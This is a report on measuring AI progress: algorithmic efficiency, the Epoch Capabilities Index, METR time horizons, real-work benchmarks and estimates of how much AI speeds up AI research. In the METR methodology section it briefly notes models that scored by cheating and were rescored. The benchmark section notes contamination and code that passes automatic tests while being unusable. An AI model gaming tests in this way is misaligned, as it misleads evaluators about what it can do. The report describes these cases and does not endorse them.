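Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting access to chips would slow progress without stopping it, because compute-independent advances could continue even if hardware growth slowed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues expect that algorithmic progress might also slow substantially, because most of the gain they measured came from running a few inventions at ever larger scale. Both can be right, since advances that work at any scale have historically contributed the smaller part of the gains. New advances would probably also be harder to discover, because a researcher with only enough compute for small trials would have rejected the compute-dependent inventions in Sanderson and colleagues'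 experiment.

Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks the correction is small for companies that compare each year's methods with the previous year's. In another invented example, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match that model, so the gain is 3.3 times. If the company had kept its runs at the 2025 level of 10^25 FLOP, the new methods would have matched what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5 times. The difference is modest because runs grew only threefold in a year, whereas a comparison with LSTMs includes a decade of growth. Davidson has asked companies to publish the real figures.

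### What "algorithmic progress" lumps together

Scale dependence is only one reason to distrust a single rate. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that analysts use "algorithmic progress" for several quite different things. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, separates them as follows, while stressing that he is not an expert on training language models:

| Kind of improvement | Examples | His view of its size |
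|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimizers, mixture of experts | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself |
| Longer inputs | Forms of attention that need less memory | Probably very important, but he has no figure |
| Engineering for particular hardware | Lower-precision arithmetic, faster software | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, then a ceiling |
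| Data | Expert-written examples, filtering, distillation | Important, but he has no overall figure |
| Changes that "efficiency" does not describe | Post-training, long reasoning, tools, images | Important, but not measurable as saved compute |

Byrnes thinks distillation is also the main reason that the cost of using a model of fixed quality has fallen about threefold a year. As the largest models improve, the small models that learn from them improve too, and soon reach a standard that once required a large model. Customers do pay less, but the small models may have improved because they learned from better large models rather than because they were better designed.

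Some of these categories can lead to double counting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving by a factor of about 4 each year. Byrnes finds that rate implausible for algorithms alone, because it would compound to about 16,000 times over seven years. He suggests that part of it is engineering that only keeps larger clusters as efficient as smaller ones. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips. Use drops to 40% because more chips are harder to coordinate, and engineers later bring it back to 60%. Counting that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and all the new chips as growth in compute, would count the same improvement twice.

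The comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* disputes Byrnes's low figure for the core algorithm. It lists more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the MIT experiments left out, including an optimizer that improves efficiency about 2 times by itself. One of the MIT researchers replied that their study covers only inventions up to 2023. Byrnes raised his estimate to 10 times after criticism from readers. The comment also shows that large training runs have used between 30% and 55% of their chips' capacity since 2019, with no dramatic improvement. This fits the idea that much engineering work only keeps that share from falling.

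The importance of data is easier to test. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as using 12 times as much compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times as much. As in the MIT experiments, the gains overlap. The joint rate of 1.57 times a year compounds to about 15 times over six years, less than the 44 times given by multiplying 12 by 3.7.

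Data may matter less in the largest models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a very large one needs so much text that strict filtering would force developers to repeat it. The benchmarks are also mostly multiple-choice questions in English, which favour some data collections over others. A test at 10^19 FLOP cannot measure how far research on model design made very large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits, which Patel and Han think was the main value of that research.

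### Evidence from training contests

Public contests offer a cleaner record, because contestants document the methods behind every entry. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, they compete to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The data stays the same, and the main contest limits models to about 124 million active parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used AI models to classify the records and estimate the FLOP behind each one.

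He found a gain of about 1.6 times a year. Nearly all of it came from using fewer operations, mostly through changes to the architecture. Better use of the hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest, though its share was probably larger in earlier years, because the contest's starting code was already highly optimized. The gains were about the same in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so these inventions seem to depend little on scale, unlike the Transformer.

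To get a yearly rate, Gundlach treats the contest as a proxy for progress since GPT-2 and spreads a roughly 30-fold gain over seven years, although contestants achieved it in about two. Some of their tricks also suit only this task and model size. Even so, the resulting rate is close to the 1.58 times a year that the MIT experiments imply for runs of about 10^18 FLOP. The agreement is weaker over 2019–2023, the years that both cover, when the contest rate implies a 6.8-fold gain and the experiments only a 2.9-fold gain. This suggests that the experiments missed some useful inventions.

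Holding the data fixed also leaves out much of the improvement in real training. Gundlach estimates that better data and better use of it would raise the 30-fold gain to around 300-fold, or 2.2 times a year. He attributes much of this increase to using the data well, for example by not training on the same text many times, and only a factor of 2 to 4 to the data's quality. Byrnes finds a similar pattern with nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He roughly breaks down this 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data.

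### Smaller training runs and compute-hungry research

None of these experiments reaches the scale of a leading company's models, but Anthropic disclosed a little about its own training runs in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Yet Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

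The low figure surprised many outsiders. In early 2025 Anthropic had told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Mollick's account on his blog. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic that the new figure includes post-training. But the figure covers "most" models, so the very largest may have used more.

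Kaplan's claims are consistent because training a model is only one use of compute. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports him as saying that research also needs huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Suppose a company can use 10^27 FLOP in a year and trains its best model with 5 × 10^25, or 5% of the total. If it lost half its chips, it could still do that training run, but it could do only about half as many of the experiments that made the run so efficient. The shortage of compute would then slow progress mainly by slowing the discovery of better methods.

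Post-training can raise capabilities without a better pre-trained model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same prediction error after pre-training but scored about 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of many benchmarks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so not all of this rise counts as saved compute, and Kaplan gives no percentage for "dominated". *My picture of the present in AI* independently estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress.

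This can be consistent with the MIT finding that most measured progress came from running old inventions at larger scale, because that study covers pre-training up to 2023, when budgets were growing quickly. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have more recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain but scale-dependent inventions cannot. Kaplan thinks that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. A shortage of chips could still hold such a developer back by leaving it less compute for finding the next improvement.

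## How fast model capabilities have been rising

Forecasters mostly track AI capabilities with two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score. The time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR introduced in 2025, is the length of task that a model can complete. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. Models have also become much better at real work, but they still do worse at it than their benchmark results suggest.

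### How the ECI puts models and benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, and some within months. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a benchmark can no longer tell them apart. A benchmark that is hard for this year's models would have been hopeless for every model of five years ago, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who used the same data for their efficiency estimates, devised the method that Epoch AI uses to join many tests together. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

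score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, models with abilities of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 would score 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%. Each model is half a unit better than the one before, but the first two steps add 32 percentage points each and the last adds only 13. Raw scores therefore make progress look slower as they approach the benchmark's maximum, and the formula corrects for this.

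The abilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown in advance, so a computer estimates them together by finding the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method works despite these gaps because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap. If some models have scores on both an old benchmark and a new one, those scores show how much harder the new one is, which makes it possible to compare models that were tested on only one of the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since it would do little to connect the benchmarks.

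The units are arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave the predicted benchmark scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. Only differences between index scores are meaningful, and older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI refits the index with new data.

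The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge is not true. It still predicts scores fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse, presumably because Anthropic and Google have different priorities. The newest benchmarks are probably somewhat easier than the index implies, since few models had scored well on them when the researchers estimated their difficulty.

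### The ECI trend and the speed-up of 2024

The record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI got this rate by fitting a line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, the last in June 2026. A separate line for models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year.

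| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Comparing 14 points with 6 somewhat exaggerates the speed-up, because the slower line includes models that were already behind the frontier. GPT-4.5, for example, scored 137.6 two months after OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.7. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI avoided this problem by looking at all frontier models together. It found that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and that METR's time horizons began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. The speed-up is fairly well established, since it appears in two different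 measures, but its size is less certain because ECI scores from before 2023 are unreliable. Its cause is also uncertain, because the estimated break in the ECI came five months before the first reasoning models, which are the obvious explanation.

Progress since then has been uneven. No model released between mid-June and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5, and by the end of that period the record was about 2 points below the trend line. Then GPT-6 Astra reached 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A week later Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at about the same level. The trend line was at 168 that month, with a 90% range for the next record of about 164.5 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 was at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend line. One score is weak evidence of another speed-up, particularly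 since the 90% interval around a single model's score is often 5 or 6 points wide, but a fluke is less likely because two companies reached that level within days of each other.

A straight line on the index does not mean that AI improves by the same amount every year. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody can say whether the 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 are as large an improvement as the next 20. The index can show that one model is better than another and roughly how many months of progress separate them, but not whether AI is improving "exponentially".

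### How METR measures the time horizon

The time horizon measures AI ability in units of time, which people already understand. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores were little help in judging what AI could do in practice. METR describes how it produces each estimate in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

First, METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean to limit the effect of very slow attempts. For some tasks, it uses estimates because it has no reliable timings.

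Next, METR connects the model to software that lets it use tools and act step by step, and runs it six times on every task. Staff look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating, and rescore them where necessary. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes people. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time at which the model succeeds half the time, and *s* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value of *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve passes through 80%.

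GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to the METR results that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points imply that *s* is about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 has about an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds, which helps explain why METR does not report one. Measuring it would require very many tiny tasks, and a few faulty ones would make the result unreliable.

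A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, which models usually finish several times faster. The model's chance of success is about even across two-hour tasks as a whole, but it varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a capable newcomer. An employee who knows the project would often need much less time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what that employee does in a day.

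### How fast the horizon has grown

METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. In January 2026 METR replaced its set of tasks with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months for the period since 2023. The latest figure, from November 2026, is 3.6 months.

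| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3× |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5× |
| Since 2023, on the January 2026 task set | 4.3 months | 6.9× |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× |

Some of the change between rows comes from the choice of tasks, as METR acknowledged when it introduced the new set. But Greenblatt's figures come from the old set and already show the faster growth. The post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which had been taking up a rapidly growing share of developers' compute. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share was too large to keep rising so quickly. The November estimate does not show a slowdown yet.

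The ECI gives a similar rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that a model's ability on their scale, *C*, predicts its horizon well, with the horizon in minutes equal to exp(3.69*C* − 4.58). Steady gains in ability therefore correspond to exponential growth in task length. The current pace of 14 ECI points a year equals about 0.59 units a year on their original scale, so the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.59), or about 9, each year and doubles every 3.8 months.

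The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by the same factor and the growth rate stays the same. METR's trend would understate the growth rate, however, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most capable people, because the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest.

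Equal multiples of time also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. By the conversion formula above, the best models crossed this easier range between early 2023 and late 2024. Correcting for this would lower the measured progress of those two years and make the later speed-up look larger.

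### How the tests wore out

By early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Two and a half months later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she does not take the 12 hours literally. METR needs many tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the horizon, the point at which the model fails half the time, and it had few. METR also had to guess how long people would take most often for the longest tasks.

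The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom. At one doubling every four months, the horizon takes well over a year to grow that much, so the measurement could not distinguish Claude Opus 4.6 from a model a year more advanced. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR extended the tests. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), their main results are that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier trend, since a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 40 hours by September if it doubled every four months. But most of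 the human times in the new set are estimates, so METR has largely given up timing people, the first step of its original method. Timing several experts for a week or more on each task would be slow and expensive, and the problem will get worse as horizons lengthen.

### Real jobs and real software

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

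This is strong evidence that the gains on benchmarks carry over to work that somebody wanted done. Over the same 13 months, the record ECI score rose by about 24 points. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, scores on a test rise fastest in the middle, which helps to explain how they could rise so quickly after models had barely scored for years. But the ECI does not predict the result closely. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, half the score of a model only 5 ECI points above it. Even the best model fell short of the professional on most projects, and a client who cannot tell in advance which ones will fail has to check them all.

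Evidence from software companies shows that AI has increased the amount of code written more than the amount of software that reaches customers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that also measured releases and downloads. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

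Both figures can be true if coding is only part of a team's work. Suppose a team spends 36% of its time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with customers. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times faster and changes nothing else, a project takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the original time, and the team releases 1.3 times as much software. The study does not establish that this is the reason, and some of the extra code may have been worth little. Either way, a forecaster who assumed that output would rise as fast as coding activity would have been badly wrong. Downloads also depend on how much software people want, which improvements in coding will not change.

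### The dispute over tasks inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how well their models do the work that their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the performance of the company's agents across several kinds of research work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. They failed 75% of the complex coding tasks related to inference, the running of trained models. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with a working week on METR's tests.

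Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the best-known trends are badly misleading. He estimates that the 80%-success horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Horizons extrapolated from the same models' ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, which widened the gap.

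The gap is real, since OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Its size is much less certain, because Naam compares the companies' data with converted ECI scores rather than with horizons that METR measured. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's in ways other than length. Employees who know a project well work faster than METR's newcomers would, so the same task counts as shorter.

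Impossible tasks matter even more, an objection that Naam lists among the critiques he answers. METR removes broken tasks, but an employee may well ask for something that cannot be done, or leave out information that the model needs. If 15% of requests are like this, the model must succeed on 94% of the feasible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, that alone cuts the 80% horizon to less than a fifth of its length. If 20% of requests were impossible, a perfect model would barely reach 80% on even the shortest tasks. An 80% horizon on unfiltered work therefore depends heavily on the requests as well as on the model. This could explain a large part of a 33-fold gap, though probably not all of it, and it would not by itself explain why the gap has widened.

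### Work that the measures miss

Models do best at tasks with clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. Models do well at them partly because developers train models on similar tasks. Reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable signal of success, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where the result may take months to appear. METR's original study found that models did worse on messier tasks. METR explains that in later work, models' performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests, which code can pass even when it is too poorly organised to use.

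METR's November update included a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the best evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are too few such tasks to calculate a growth rate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

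Benchmark scores can also rise because models have become better at the test itself. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, was no longer useful, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of its problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Combining many benchmarks limits how much any one of them can distort the ECI. It does not help if developers tune their models to the general style of such tests, and there is no good estimate of how much they do. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which makes it less likely that models have already seen the answers.

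None of these measures covers physical work. Even the Remote Labor Index includes only projects that a freelancer can deliver over the internet. METR found similar exponential growth in several fields besides software, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Forecasters can draw directly on these trends to predict when AI will do all of a company's coding, but they need separate evidence about robots to predict when machines will do every job, including nursing and plumbing.

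## How much AI is speeding up AI research

As in software teams, faster coding speeds up a researcher's whole job by less, because the job also includes deciding what to test and interpreting the results. Overall progress speeds up even less, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and some progress comes from larger training runs rather than better methods. By the estimates below, eight times as much code makes progress only about 1.5 times faster. Many public disagreements about AI's effect on AI research come from confusing these three speedups. There is less evidence about the speedup of the whole job than about coding, and less still about overall progress.

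### From more code to faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per person per day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the increase would mean for a researcher's total output. The assumptions and conclusion are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

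He starts with the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use for a product that needs more than one input:

*Y* = *K*^β × *R*^(1−β)

*Y* is research output, *K* is the amount of code, *R* is the amount of all other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Suppose AI helps only with coding, so *R* stays the same. If the amount of code grows by a factor *M*, research output grows by the researcher uplift

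*U* = *M*^β

With half of the time spent on coding and eight times as much code, *U* is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

This formula fixes how easily code can replace other work. A more general one, with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), lets the analyst vary that through a parameter σ. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, as a left shoe is of little use without a right one. When σ is high, code is a good substitute. If *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, then

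*U* = [β × *g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1)

Anthropic published *M* but not *g*. The two differ because researchers change how much of their time they spend coding. With σ at 2, for example, a *g* of 4.8 gives *U* = 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5 = 2.9 and *M* = 4.8²/2.9, which is about 8. Kwa did the same for other values of σ:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
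|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would write eight times as much only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free most of their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough, because researchers shift their time towards coding. The stability is partly luck, because these two effects cancel almost exactly when code output has grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

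The result is more sensitive to β. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 1.9. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, which lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. If AI-assisted code is 1.83 times as long, a figure Kwa took from an earlier METR experiment and calls "sketchy", the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. Researchers may also write some code that is barely worth having because working with AI is fun. However, the calculation leaves out AI's help with anything except code, which would raise the uplift. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

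Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research took the next step in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He measures uplift as "serial labor acceleration". An uplift of 4 means that a company would be equally happy with its present AI tools or with no AI and staff who did everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings. He guesses that algorithmic progress then speeds up by

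*U*^0.55 × *X*^0.45

where *X* is the growth in experimental compute relative to its usual trend. If compute stays on trend, *X* is 1 and a fourfold uplift makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times faster. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which the uplift doesn't affect. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times faster.

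Combining his formula with Kwa's Cobb-Douglas result gives the whole chain:

| Step | Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | Anthropic's count | 8× |
| The researcher's whole job | 8^0.5 | 2.8× |
| Algorithmic progress | 2.83^0.55 | 1.8× |
| Overall progress | 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3 | 1.5× |

Nobody knows the exponents well. Greenblatt finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, with compute making up the rest. A fourfold uplift would then make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

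The definition of uplift matters just as much. If last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, the uplift is probably less than 4, because people with AI do many things they would otherwise skip. Having four times as many staff would also help less than having the same staff work four times faster, since large teams are harder to coordinate. Greenblatt wrote his article because Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain without making clear which of these it meant. His own low-confidence guess for the serial uplift at Anthropic was 1.55, which by his formula multiplies the speed of progress by only about 1.2.

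### What trials and surveys have found

In early 2025 METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. Kwa attributes the slowdown partly to inexperience with the tools, and the models were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown has little bearing on AI companies today. But because the developers were wrong about even the direction of the effect, survey estimates of its size may also be wrong.

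METR could not simply repeat the trial in 2026, because too many developers were unwilling to work without AI. This creates a selection problem. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If she keeps the first five out of the trial because she won't risk having to do them without AI, the trial will show no effect. The developers' reluctance suggests that AI had become useful to them, but it doesn't show how useful. METR instead surveyed engineers and researchers, who on average reported an uplift of around 2x.

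Staff at AI companies report much larger gains. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. By October, staff who answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions were reporting 12 times as much. METR treats those polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

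None of this measures whether AI can choose good experiments, which may matter more than coding when compute is scarce. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested that skill on eight new research tasks, including selecting training data, fine-tuning models and making them resist adversarial prompts. The tested model only designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on one Nvidia H100 chip, using up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent and compute budget but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

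Each model's score measured how efficiently it used compute compared with the best expert. If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model needed 10, the model scored 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The best models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0).

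However, the quality of the models' final results did not start improving faster. Relative to the experts' results, it doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner than earlier ones did, but their final results have not made a similar jump. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found that all of them tuned, combined or modified published methods rather than inventing new ones. The human submissions contained no inventions either, so this is partly a limitation of the tasks.

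Real research is also messier than the benchmark. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts were better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The benchmark also does not test whether a researcher can choose problems worth solving.

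This kind of efficiency gain has the same effect as extra experimental compute. If the full 2.3-fold gain carried over to a company's research, Greenblatt's formula would give 2.3^0.45, or 1.45 times faster algorithmic progress, and about 1.3 times faster progress overall. These figures are probably too high, because the tasks are so clean. Still, through such gains AI could help even where compute, rather than labour, is the main constraint.

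### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence from inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time researchers inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the data covered unreleased models, but that the researchers did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

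METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

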